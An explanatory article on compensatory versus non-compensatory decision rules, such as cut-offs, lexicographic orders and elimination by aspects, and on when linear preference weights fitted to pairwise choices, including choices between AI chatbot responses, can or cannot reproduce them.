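# Non-compensatory decision rules and the limits of linear preference weights

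## What a weighted sum assumes about choices

Under a non-compensatory decision rule, an option's strengths cannot make up for certain weaknesses. Someone who refuses any flat above a certain rent, however large and sunny, follows such a rule. So does an editor who rejects every summary with a factual error before considering how well it reads. Under a compensatory rule, high values on some properties can make up for a low value on another, so the sunny flat may be worth the extra rent.

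Most statistical models of preference are compensatory. They score each option by multiplying its measured properties by fixed weights and adding the results, so enough of one desirable property can make up for a lack of another. Economists and marketing researchers have long fitted such models to choices between products. Developers of AI systems now fit them to people's choices between AI responses, and use the fitted weights to decide which response a person gets.

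### Attributes, weights and the trade-off rate

An attribute is a property on which one can score options. For a response from a chatbot, accuracy and brevity will do as examples. Suppose both run from 0 to 10, and suppose a user's weights are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity. The score of a response is then

$$U = 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.25 \times \text{brevity}.$$

This is a weighted sum, also called a linear utility. A response with accuracy 8 and brevity 3 scores 4.75, and so does one with accuracy 7 and brevity 5, so the user should be indifferent between them. Two extra points of brevity make up for one lost point of accuracy. This trade-off rate equals the ratio of the weights, 0.5 to 0.25, or two to one.

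A weighted sum makes the strong assumption that accuracy trades against brevity at a constant rate. If the accuracy scores drop to 2 and 1 and the brevity scores stay the same, the two responses tie again, at 1.75. A user might give up a point of accuracy near the top of the scale for a more concise answer, but not when the answer is already mostly wrong, and no choice of weights can express that preference.

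The weights also can't be interpreted without the scales they multiply. With the numbers above, the full range of brevity adds 2.5 points to the score, as much as five points of accuracy. If one response is six points more accurate than another, the less accurate one can't make up the difference through brevity, even though the rule is compensatory in form.

Additive utility is a looser assumption. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, write it as

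$$v(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, v_i(x_i),$$

where each $v_i$ is a function of one attribute, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The functions may be curved or stepped. The first few points of accuracy may count for more than the last few, for instance. A weighted sum is the special case in which every function is a straight line.

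Under an additive utility, the trade-off rate between accuracy and brevity can depend only on the levels of accuracy and brevity. If a user's willingness to swap accuracy for brevity depends on how polite the response is, no additive utility describes that user. The general condition, mutual preferential independence, requires preferences over any subset of the attributes to stay the same whatever the levels of the rest. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more attributes, an additive utility exists if and only if this condition holds.

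Their own example shows how easily an analyst can build the wrong sum even when the condition holds. A person values a life by multiplying its quality (on a scale from 0 to 1), the square root of its length in years, and some function of consumption. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, so an additive utility exists. But if an analyst asks this person for the midpoint between qualities of 0.2 and 1.0, the person will naturally say 0.6, while the additive form needs about 0.447. A sum built from the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order.

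### From scores to probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, and a model that allowed no errors would collapse at the first one. The usual remedy, which Hess and Train (2017) give as the standard form in choice modelling, is to add a random term to each option's score, standing for everything the analyst does not observe. Under a suitable distribution for that term, the chance that a person chooses option A over option B is

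$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}.$$

This is the logistic choice model, called the Bradley-Terry model when it is applied to pairs. Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An option that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, by two points 88 percent, and by three points 95 percent.

The Bradley-Terry model began as a way of ranking competitors from the results of their matches, and chatbot leaderboards still use it that way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. Individual responses are harder to score because annotators typically compare each one only once, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. The score has to be predicted from measured features of the response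 instead. The simplest method, which the paper traces to Springall (1973), is to make the score a linear combination of those features. Fitting the model is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

The Bradley-Terry formula above needs only a score for each option, so linearity is a separate assumption. In much of AI training, a neural network computes that score.

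Estimation finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For example, if a user compares pairs of equally brief responses in which one is a point more accurate, and picks the more accurate one 62 percent of the time, the weight on accuracy is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If the user picks the briefer of two equally accurate responses 56 percent of the time when the gap is one point, the same calculation gives a weight on brevity of about 0.25. In real data, the responses in a pair usually differ in more than one attribute, so the software estimates all the weights together.

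Even when the model is exactly right, choices identify only the product of each weight and a common scale factor, which reflects how noisy the user's choices are (Bierlaire, *Note on the scale parameter*). Weights of 2 and 1 favour the same option in every pair as weights of 0.5 and 0.25, but they describe a more consistent user. Only the ratio of the weights can therefore be interpreted, and even then the pairs must vary enough to identify it. If every pair sets one point of accuracy against two points of brevity, a thousand more such pairs will still identify only one combination of the two weights, and will leave their ratio unknown unless the user is indifferent between the options.

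### Weights for AI outputs

Fitting weights for each user preserves disagreements that a single shared score would average away. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model scores the two responses about equally and serves neither user.

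A common approach is to use the same attribute scores for all users and let only the weights differ. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) uses the simplest form of this approach. Existing scoring models rate each response on attributes such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The user compares pairs of responses, and an algorithm infers that user's weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also weights shared scores separately for each user, but it learns the scoring functions from data, and they need not correspond to nameable attributes.

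*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one specialist model per attribute, 29 in all for summarising radiology reports. It estimates a user's weights from pairwise choices with a Bradley-Terry model, then blends the specialists' parameters in those proportions to make a personal model. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) chooses between six tutoring styles for each student, also using a linear utility and a logistic model of choice.

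Almost all of the users in these experiments were simulated. Oh and colleagues generated their test choices from the same weighted-sum formula that their method fits, so good results there show that the method recovers weights when weights exist. Shen and colleagues and Puech and colleagues mostly had language models play users described in words. This is a harder test, but it is still not evidence that human users trade attributes at a constant rate.

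### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who reports that a set of weights fits a user may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

A weighted sum can be read as a claim about thinking, that the person weighs every attribute and adds up the results. Psychologists call this strategy the weighted additive rule and contrast it with shortcuts such as take-the-best, which decides by the most informative attribute on which the options differ and ignores the rest. Choices alone cannot show which strategy someone used. Martignon and Hoffrage observed that take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum whose weights fall off steeply enough. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* (Wichary and Smolen, 2016) builds on this observation and proposes that people compute a weighted sum every time, with very uneven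 weights when they seem to be using a shortcut.

A more modest claim is that the weights predict choices, whatever the person was thinking. Researchers can test this directly by holding back some choices and counting how many the model gets right. "Right" could mean the correct probability or only the correct winner. Sun and colleagues argue that a score only needs to rank responses correctly to pick out the good ones.

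The most important assumption in practice is that the weights will predict the person's choices among new options, which good prediction on old pairs does not guarantee. Suppose a user rejects any response with accuracy below 4, but every response in the data is above that floor. Weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity may predict those choices very well. But a new response with accuracy 3 and brevity 10 scores 4.0, while one with accuracy 5 and brevity 5 scores 3.75, so the weighted sum ranks the response the user would reject above the other. A system that searches for high scores will find such options more often than chance would.

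The tutoring experiment gives some idea of the size of the gap, at least for simulated students. Puech and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall of the answers shown against the student's favourite, and counted only the part that a perfect choice of styles could have avoided. Their method removed 44 to 48 percent of this avoidable regret on new students and topics. That was 54 to 57 percent of what the best linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight, could remove, which implies that even the hindsight rule left between about a tenth and a quarter of it. One can't attribute all of that remainder to linearity, because the rule used only the style on offer and a rating of how well it suited the question, and the regret measure treated some of the simulated students' inconsistency as preference.

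Using weights to build a model adds another step that can fail. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that accurate weights do not guarantee the intended trade-off in the blended model, because that also requires assuming that the best blend for a person matches the person's weights. After 100 choices, their method's weights varied less from sample to sample than plain maximum-likelihood weights did, but on radiology summaries the models built from them won only 28 percent of the decided comparisons against models built from the plain weights.

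### Conflict pairs

If one response is both more accurate and briefer than another, every weighted sum with positive weights scores it higher, and almost anyone would choose it. That choice therefore reveals little about how a person trades accuracy against brevity. Conflict pairs, in which each option is better on some attribute, reveal more. A user who chooses one extra point of accuracy over two extra points of brevity must, barring error, weight a point of accuracy more than twice as heavily as a point of brevity.

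The term concerns attributes, not disagreement between people. It matches what researchers who train models on several objectives call a preference conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) says that objectives conflict on a pair of responses when at least two objectives favour different ones.

How common conflict pairs are depends on the data. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted them in two public datasets of rated responses. In BeaverTails, where the attributes are helpfulness and harmlessness, 53.8 percent of pairs were in conflict. In HelpSteer, the share was 11.9 percent with three attributes and 17.9 percent with all five. On data like HelpSteer's, a model with any positive weights could therefore agree with a sensible chooser on about 82 percent of pairs.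 Overall accuracy means little without the model's accuracy on the conflict pairs.

Conflict pairs can be common even when the attributes are not opposed overall. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports how often two scoring models put a pair of responses in the same order. On dialogue, they systematically disagreed. On a summarisation task, they agreed close to half the time, as unrelated scores would. The paper describes the summarisation objectives as barely conflicting, since improving one need not worsen the other, but roughly half the pairs were still in conflict.

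Training methods often treat these pairs as a nuisance. Li and colleagues found that results worsened as the share of conflicts in the training data rose, while Vu and colleagues found that removing all conflicts can discard useful information. These pairs are more clearly useful for estimating one person's weights, because they force the person to make a trade-off.

Choices between a more accurate response and a briefer one can also show that a user's rate of exchange isn't constant. Suppose one response is a point more accurate and the other is three points briefer. With the weights used above, the briefer one leads by 0.25 and should win 56 percent of the time, whether the accuracies are 9 and 8 or 3 and 2, because the model uses only the differences. A user who reliably picks the briefer response in the first case and the more accurate one in the second does not have a constant rate,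 though an additive utility with a curve for accuracy could still fit those choices. A user who always picks the more accurate response, however much longer it is, has no ordinary rate of exchange to estimate. A user who requires a minimum accuracy may trade accuracy for brevity above that minimum but not below it. The remaining questions are which of these departures a weighted sum can accommodate, and how often the others lead it to pick a response that the user would have refused.

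## How the main non-compensatory rules work

A user who always takes the more accurate response and a user who only insists on a minimum of accuracy both refuse some trade-offs, but they can choose differently from the same set of responses. Psychologists and economists have described several such rules since the 1950s. To compare them, suppose a chatbot offers four responses to one question, with these scores from 0 to 10:

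| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5.8 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7.1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 |

The last column uses weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity. A user who adds up the weighted scores will pick C. The rules below use the same twelve scores, and each of the four responses wins under at least one of them.

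### Floors

A cut-off is the lowest value of an attribute that a person will accept. Under the conjunctive rule, the person sets a cut-off for every attribute and accepts an option only if it meets all of them. If $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$ and $k_i$ is the cut-off, the condition is

$$x_i \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With cut-offs of 5 on every attribute, B and C are acceptable. A fails on completeness and brevity. D fails only on accuracy, where it is one point short, and its two perfect scores don't make up for this. The rule only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable, so someone who needs a single response must choose between B and C in some other way.

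The disjunctive rule requires an option to meet the standard on at least one attribute, and the standard is usually much higher than in the conjunctive rule. A user who requires a 10 on at least one attribute accepts only D, despite its poor accuracy. The rule is still non-compensatory because scores below the standard can't add up to a pass. C fails with 9s on two attributes, and more 9s wouldn't help it. Clyde Coombs, Robyn Dawes and Hillel Einhorn developed the conjunctive and disjunctive rules in the 1960s and early 1970s.

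### Taking the first acceptable option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon suggested that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and the pleasantness of the work would have an aspiration level for each, the minimum they would accept, and a satisfactory job would have to reach all of them. Economists assumed that people work out the payoff of every option and take the highest, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in choices of any complexity.

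So far this is the conjunctive rule. Simon added that people often examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. The following year he called this "satisficing", from "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

Suppose a user with cut-offs of 5 reads the responses from A to D. She rejects A, accepts B and never opens C or D. If she reads from D to A instead, she rejects D and accepts C. Her cut-offs are the same both times, so an analyst who doesn't know the reading order can't predict whether she will choose B or C. Simon made the same point about chess players, who generally play the first forced mate they find. One can't predict which mate they will play without a theory of the order in which they look.

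Someone selling a house can't choose the order in which offers arrive, and may have to answer one before seeing the next. Simon showed that if the seller knows how likely each future offer is, the best floor for today, meaning the lowest price she should accept, equals the amount she can expect to get by waiting and setting the best floors from tomorrow on. Taking the first offer above that day's floor maximises the expected price, so satisficing can be optimal. But calculating the floor takes almost complete knowledge of future offers. Simon thought that a real seller starts with a high floor and adjusts it as offers come in.

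Floors can move in other choices too. Simon proposed, as a "vague principle", that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Suppose the user starts with a floor of 8 on all three attributes. No response passes at 8 or 7, and only C passes at 6, so she chooses C whatever order she reads them in. Lowering a common floor in small enough steps always leads to the response whose worst score is highest. C's worst score is 6, compared with 5 for B, 4 for D and 2 for A.

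### Putting one attribute first

Under the lexicographic rule, a person compares the options on the most important attribute and takes the best. If several options tie for best, the person compares only those on the next most important attribute. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter, then the second. Peter Fishburn surveyed the mathematics of such orderings in 1974.

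A user who puts accuracy first picks A. She doesn't consider its scores of 3 and 2 on the other attributes, and raising C's completeness and brevity to 10 wouldn't change her choice.

Two users can both truthfully say that accuracy comes first, but how much the lower attributes matter to each depends on how finely they score accuracy. If one uses a scale with decimals, exact ties are rare and accuracy decides nearly every choice. If the other records only whether a response contains a serious error, and A, B and C contain none, those three tie on accuracy and C wins on completeness.

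Take-the-best, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced in 1996, applies the same procedure to a different task, judging which of two options ranks higher on something that can be checked. Wichary and Smolen give the example of judging which of two diamonds is more expensive from their size, colour and proportions. Psychologists call such attributes cues. The person goes through the cues in order of validity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer when it distinguishes between the options. The person then chooses the option favoured by the first cue on which the two differ.

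For example, suppose someone has to guess which of two responses a panel of experts preferred, and knows only whether each response reaches 7 on each attribute. In the past, when only one response reached 7 on accuracy, the panel preferred it 80 percent of the time. The figure was 70 percent for completeness and 60 percent for brevity. Between A and C, only A reaches 7 on accuracy, so the person picks A. A and B both reach 7 on accuracy, so the person moves on to completeness and picks B. C and D have the same answers on all three attributes, so the person has to guess at random.

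Take-the-best orders cues by how well they predict the outcome, and a person can get that order wrong. If brevity best predicted a panel's choices, it would come first, even if the person guessing those choices cared little about brevity. When someone chooses by taste, the order of attributes expresses what they care about most.

### Ignoring small differences

The lexicographic rule can seem too strict when one option is only slightly better than another. A lexicographic semiorder avoids this by treating differences up to a set size as ties. Duncan Luce described orderings with such thresholds in 1956, and Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, combined them with the lexicographic rule. He imagined an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that test scores aren't perfectly reliable. The employer chooses the applicant with the higher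 IQ score if the two scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced applicant.

Suppose a user compares accuracy first, and compares completeness only when the accuracy gap is 1 point or less. A and B count as equally accurate, and B is more complete. B is also more accurate than C and D, by 2 and 4 points, so the user picks B.

If the user ignores gaps of up to 2 points, her preferences form a cycle. B still beats A on completeness. C now ties with B on accuracy and beats it on completeness. But A beats C because it is 3 points more accurate. Preferences like these are intransitive, so no model that gives each response a single fixed score can reproduce them.

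Her choice from the full set then depends on how she compares the responses. If she reads from A to D and keeps the winner of each comparison, she moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to D. She ends with the least accurate of the four even though she puts accuracy first, because each drop in accuracy was small enough to ignore. She ends with B if she reads from D to A, or if she first keeps every response within 2 points of the most accurate one and then compares those on completeness.

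Tversky tried to produce such circles with real choices. He gave Harvard undergraduates pairs drawn from five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a slice of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to overlook.

One student chose the larger prize 75 to 85 percent of the time when the gambles were adjacent in the series, but only 15 percent of the time when they came from opposite ends. Tversky rejected transitive preferences for five of the eight students in the main experiment, and the lexicographic semiorder for only one. He had picked these eight out of 18 because they showed the pattern in an earlier session, so the result establishes that the rule occurs but is little evidence of how common it is.

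### Eliminating by one feature at a time

All of the rules so far give the same answer every time if the person's standards and the reading order stay the same, but elimination by aspects can give different answers. Tversky (1972) proposed this theory in *Elimination by aspects*. It treats each option as a set of aspects, which are features that the option either has or lacks. An aspect can be a category, such as the colour of a car, or a threshold on a scale, such as a price below some limit.

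The person draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its importance, and drops every option that lacks it. She then draws again from the aspects that still distinguish the remaining options, and continues until one option is left.

Suppose a user looks for three aspects in the four responses:

- accuracy of at least 8, with a weight of 5, which A and B have;
- completeness of at least 7, with a weight of 3, which B, C and D have;
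- brevity of 10, with a weight of 2, which only D has.

If she draws accuracy first, A and B remain, and completeness then eliminates A, leaving B. If she draws brevity first, only D remains. If she draws completeness first, she drops A and draws again, so the choice still depends on whether she draws accuracy or brevity first. She therefore picks B with probability 5/7 and D with probability 2/7. She never picks C, which has the highest weighted sum.

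For a choice between two options, the whole process reduces to a short formula. Let $w(x \setminus y)$ be the total weight of the aspects that $x$ has and $y$ lacks. Then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{w(x \setminus y)}{w(x \setminus y) + w(y \setminus x)}.$$

The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* trace this formula to an earlier book by Frank Restle, whose theory Tversky extended to larger sets. Aspects that both options share do not affect the choice probabilities. Between A and C, the only aspect unique to A is accuracy and the only one unique to C is completeness, so the user picks A with probability 5/8. Between A and B, the user always picks B because A has no aspect that B lacks.

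Elimination by aspects also handles near-duplicates better than a logistic choice model. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) uses an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose a person is equally likely to buy a recording of a Beethoven symphony or one of a Debussy suite. A shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. A logistic model that gives all three recordings equal scores would predict that Debussy's share drops from a half to a third. Under elimination by aspects, the person in effect chooses between the composers first, so Debussy's share stays close to a half.

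Kohli and Jedidi also prove that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a lexicographic rule in which the order of the aspects varies randomly between occasions. This fits Tversky's own interpretation that the choice at any given moment is deterministic, and that the probabilities reflect different states of mind at different moments.

The randomness therefore differs from that in the logistic model, where an option with a much lower score rarely wins. Under elimination by aspects, the user picks D two times out of seven, even though half of the total weight is on accuracy, because on those occasions the user considers brevity before accuracy.

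Researchers often use a simpler version that takes the attributes in a fixed order. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986), the person starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below its cut-off, and then does the same for the next attribute. With the cut-offs above, this always leads to B.

### Screening first, weighing afterwards

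People can also combine cut-offs with weights. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe someone looking for a flat who rules out any commute over thirty minutes, then any rent over $1,500, then anything with fewer than two bedrooms. Once the list is short enough, the person compares the "finalists" by weighing their good and bad points.

With a cut-off of 5 on every attribute, only B and C pass out of the four responses, and C then wins on weighted score by 7.5 to 7.1. C also has the highest weighted score of all four, so screening doesn't change the result here. If the user raises the accuracy cut-off to 7, C drops out and B wins.

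### Why people use these rules

People use non-compensatory rules largely because weighing every attribute takes effort. Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, treated effort and accuracy as separate, measurable quantities. They broke each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the steps needed to reach a decision.

The table below gives a rough version of this count for the four responses, on the assumption that a user checking a response against a standard looks at accuracy, then completeness, then brevity, and stops as soon as the outcome for that response is clear.

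| Rule | Choice | Scores read | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | C | 12 | 12 |
| Cut-offs of 5, then weights | C | 9 | 6 |
| A perfect 10 on anything | D | 11 | 0 |
| Accuracy first | A | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy first, ignoring gaps of 1 | B | 6 | 0 |
| First to meet cut-offs of 5, reading from A | B | 5 | 0 |
| First to meet cut-offs of 5, reading from D | C | 4 | 0 |
| Elimination by aspects, accuracy drawn first | B | 6 | 0 |
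| Elimination by aspects, brevity drawn first | D | 4 | 0 |

The big savings in reading come from stopping early or looking at only one attribute. Refusing trade-offs saves little by itself, since the search for a perfect 10 takes almost as many readings as the weighted sum. A rule can also save effort and remain compensatory. One that Payne and colleagues studied adds the raw scores without weighting them. For the four responses, this avoids all twelve multiplications but leaves C and D tied at 24.

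The savings grow with the number of options. With forty responses, the weighted sum requires 120 scores and the lexicographic rule requires 40, while a satisficer may still need only a handful. Payne and colleagues cite earlier work by Payne in which people relied more on simplifying rules as the number of options increased. In a more extreme case from chess, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, can unfold in about $10^{24}$ ways. By searching only for moves that led to a clearly good position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried.

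Johnson and Payne simulated choices between gambles to test whether rules that save effort still lead to good choices. They counted a rule as accurate if it led to the gamble with the highest expected value. Some simple rules were nearly as accurate as the full expected-value calculation and took far less work, but none did well in every situation. Comparing only the most likely outcome of each gamble was the most accurate simple rule when probabilities varied widely within a gamble. When the probabilities were similar, a rule that left them out did well.

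Johnson and Payne also removed dominated gambles, those that were no better than some other gamble in any respect and worse in at least one. The accuracy of some rules then fell almost to chance. Dominated gambles are easy to reject, so including them can make a crude rule look accurate. Without them, each gamble in a pair is better than the other in some respect, so a rule's accuracy depends on how well it handles trade-offs.

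Time pressure can reverse the ranking of the rules. Suppose a user computes weighted sums starting with A and has to stop after two responses. She picks B without having looked at C or D. In the time she takes to read those six scores, a user who puts accuracy first can compare all four responses on that attribute. When Payne and colleagues ran simulations with time limits, several simple rules were clearly more accurate than the weighted sum. They also ran two experiments tracking which information people looked at and in what order. People adapted to time pressure and to the kind of options they faced, broadly in line with the simulation results.

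Memory sometimes limits which strategies people can use. Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014), in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*, describe an experiment by Eloise Coupey in which only some participants could take notes. Of those who could, 94 percent used a strategy that evaluated one option at a time, as a weighted sum does, compared with 40 percent of those who could not. Ettlin and colleagues caution that the method relied on subjective coding of people's notes, but coding alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 54 percentage points.

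Wichary and Smolen describe an experiment in which Wichary and others showed participants either upsetting or neutral pictures. Stronger emotional arousal led people to look at less information, focus on the most important cue and use simpler rules.

Some people could do the arithmetic but don't want to. Payne and colleagues note that simple rules avoid trade-offs between values as well as saving effort. A person may find it unpleasant, or even improper, to decide how much brevity would make up for a dangerous error. Simon argued that people generally have no set of weights for comparing the parts of a complex payoff, in which case there would be no answer to find.

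Walasek and Brown (2023) consider the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. They connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining different voters' rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The same problem arises when one person can only rank options separately on each attribute and has to combine those rankings.

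### Shortcuts and requirements

Two people can follow the same rule but feel differently about the options it excludes. One tenant may filter out flats above $1,500 a month as a shortcut, to avoid reading hundreds of listings, and be glad to hear about one at $1,510 with a garden. Another may depend on a housing allowance capped at $1,500. Hearing about the flat with the garden would not change his mind, because his limit is a requirement that he still endorses after reflection.

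The same goes for chatbot users. A user may skip every long response because she has twenty to get through, but she would happily read one if it were the only good answer. A pharmacist who rejects any response with a wrong dose is unlikely to change her mind when she has more time.

To tell the two apart, one has to ask what the person would want with enough time, full information and the excluded option in view. One of Tversky's gamblers explained that he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. This suggests that they would have seen their intransitive choices as mistakes, and that they ignored small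 differences as a shortcut. The employer who distrusts small gaps in test scores has a better defence, since the gaps may be only measurement error.

The distinction also affects how to interpret research on effort and accuracy. To call a simple rule inaccurate, researchers need a standard of correct choice, and Payne and colleagues note that for choices without risk this standard is often the weighted sum itself. By that standard, a user choosing between only A and D makes an error if she rejects D for its accuracy of 4. But if she does require an accuracy of 5, her choice is correct and the standard is wrong. If Simon is right that people often have no weights to begin with, there may be no full calculation for the rule to approximate.

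A preference model should preserve a person's requirements but not copy their shortcuts. A shortcut depends on the circumstances of the choice. A user who took the first acceptable response from a list of twenty may weigh everything carefully when she has only two, so a model that copies the shortcut will repeat omissions she would want to correct. A requirement should hold in both settings, and a model that loses it through averaging will recommend responses she would refuse.

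People can also overstate their requirements. A user may say she never accepts an accuracy below 5, then accept a response at 4.8 because it is the only complete one. Her apparent cut-off is then a very steep trade-off, in which a small shortfall in accuracy counts heavily against a response but enough completeness can still make up for it.

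## Which rules a weighted sum can reproduce

A weighted sum can often reproduce a lexicographic rule, even though researchers usually class weighted sums as compensatory and lexicographic rules as non-compensatory. Giesen, Laue and Nimczick point out in *Measuring a Lexicographic Bias in Linear Conjoint Analysis Models* that a linear model can represent any strict lexicographic ranking when every attribute has a finite number of levels. A weighted sum can reproduce cut-offs only after the analyst recodes the scores, and a few rules are incompatible with any score.

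A score reproduces a rule if the person prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher score. For a rule that only accepts or rejects, the accepted options must be exactly those whose scores reach some threshold.

### Priorities on whole-number scores

Suppose a user compares responses on accuracy, then completeness, then brevity, and each score is a whole number from 0 to 10. Brevity comes last, so give it a weight of 1. One point of completeness has to outweigh any possible difference in brevity, which is 10 at most, so a weight of 11 is enough. One point of accuracy has to outweigh the largest possible differences in completeness and brevity together. These come to 10 × 11 + 10 × 1 = 120, so a weight of 121 is enough:

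$$U = 121 \times \text{accuracy} + 11 \times \text{completeness} + \text{brevity}.$$

The closest comparison is between a response that scores 7, 0 and 0 and one that scores 6, 10 and 10. The more accurate response wins by 847 to 846. If the weight on accuracy were 120, the two would tie, and a lower weight would reverse their order.

Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, give the general condition. Number the attributes from the most important to the least. Let $w_k$ be the weight on attribute $k$, $s_k$ the smallest gap between two of its levels, and $R_k$ the gap between its lowest and highest levels. A weighted sum with positive weights reproduces the lexicographic rule if and only if

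$$w_k s_k > \sum_{j>k} w_j R_j$$

for every attribute except the last. In words, the smallest step on any attribute must be worth more than everything below it combined.

This condition is sufficient because, if $k$ is the most important attribute on which two options differ, the option that is better on $k$ leads by at least $w_k s_k$ there. The options are tied on all more important attributes, and the less important ones can reduce the lead by at most the sum on the right, so that option still has the higher total. The condition is also necessary. If it fails for some attribute, there is a pair like the one above, in which one option is a single step better on that attribute and the other has the best possible scores on everything less important. The weighted sum then either ties the two or ranks the wrong one higher.

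That argument depends on every combination of scores being possible. For a smaller set of options, the weights may not need to differ nearly as much. The chatbot's four responses had accuracy scores of 9, 8, 6 and 4, and weights of 10, 1 and 1 rank them in that order, with totals of 95, 92, 78 and 60. But the same weights would rank a response with scores of 6, 10 and 10 above one with 7, 0 and 0, by 80 to 70. Weights that match a lexicographic rule on every observed choice can therefore still violate it on a new one.

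The numbers 121, 11 and 1 are the place values of a three-digit number in base 11. Kohli and Jedidi credit Kohli with observing that all number systems are lexicographic, including those whose base changes from digit to digit, such as hours, minutes and seconds. To convert a time to seconds, we weight its hours, minutes and seconds by 3,600, 60 and 1, and one hour is a second longer than 59 minutes and 59 seconds.

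With yes/no attributes, each weight only has to be half the previous one. Take-the-best with three cues makes the same choices as a sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. The same weights reproduce an elimination rule that goes through three desired features in a fixed order, provided the person skips any feature that no remaining option has.

Many sets of weights satisfy the condition. Weights of 1,000, 50 and 1 reproduce the user's rule exactly, and so do 121, 11 and 1, but the first set weights accuracy 20 times as heavily as completeness and the second only 11 times. Since a lexicographic chooser has no rate of exchange between attributes, the ratio reflects only which permitted weights the software happened to return. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against reading these weights as measures of how much each attribute is worth.

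### Priorities on a continuous scale

The weights grow quickly as the scales get finer. If raters score all three attributes to one decimal place, the smallest step is 0.1 and the range is still 10, so weights of 10,201, 101 and 1 work. With two decimal places, the weight on accuracy rises to about a million. Only the last attribute can have an arbitrarily fine scale, because its smallest step doesn't have to outweigh any lower-ranked attributes.

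If accuracy and brevity can both take any real value from 0 to 10, no choice of weights lets a weighted sum reproduce a lexicographic order over them. Kohli and Jedidi cite a more general result, known at least since Gérard Debreu's 1954 work, that no real-valued utility function of any form can represent such an order.

The proof supposes that a utility $u$ exists and derives a contradiction. Accuracy comes first, and brevity breaks ties.

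1. For each accuracy level $a$, the user prefers the response $(a, 10)$ to $(a, 0)$, so $u(a, 10) > u(a, 0)$. There is a gap between these two numbers, and every gap on the number line contains a fraction. Pick one and call it $q_a$.
2. If $b$ is a higher accuracy level than $a$, the user prefers $(b, 0)$ to $(a, 10)$. The whole gap for $b$ therefore lies above the whole gap for $a$, and $q_b$ is greater than $q_a$.
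3. Every accuracy level between 0 and 10 thus has a fraction of its own.

But a numbered list can include all the fractions, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every real number between 0 and 10. There are too few fractions to give each of these real numbers a different one, so $u$ can't exist.

The proof never assumes that $u$ is a sum, or even continuous, so a more flexible model that still gives each option a single score wouldn't help. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, note that a lexicographic order on three continuous attributes can't be reduced to a lexicographic comparison of two scores either, and that the same holds for $n$ attributes and $n-1$ scores for any larger $n$.

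Scores that can be any fraction from 0 to 10 are a middle case between whole numbers and the full continuum. An additive utility still fails, because each rise in accuracy, however small, would have to add more than the full value of brevity. Any number of accuracy levels fit between 0 and 10, so the total would have to be infinite. But a non-additive utility does exist. Tversky noted that transitive preferences always have a utility when the options are finite in number or can be put in a numbered list. One such utility gives each option in the list the sum of $1/2^n$ over every option $n$ that it beats. If one option beats another, it also beats everything the other option beats, so its score is higher.

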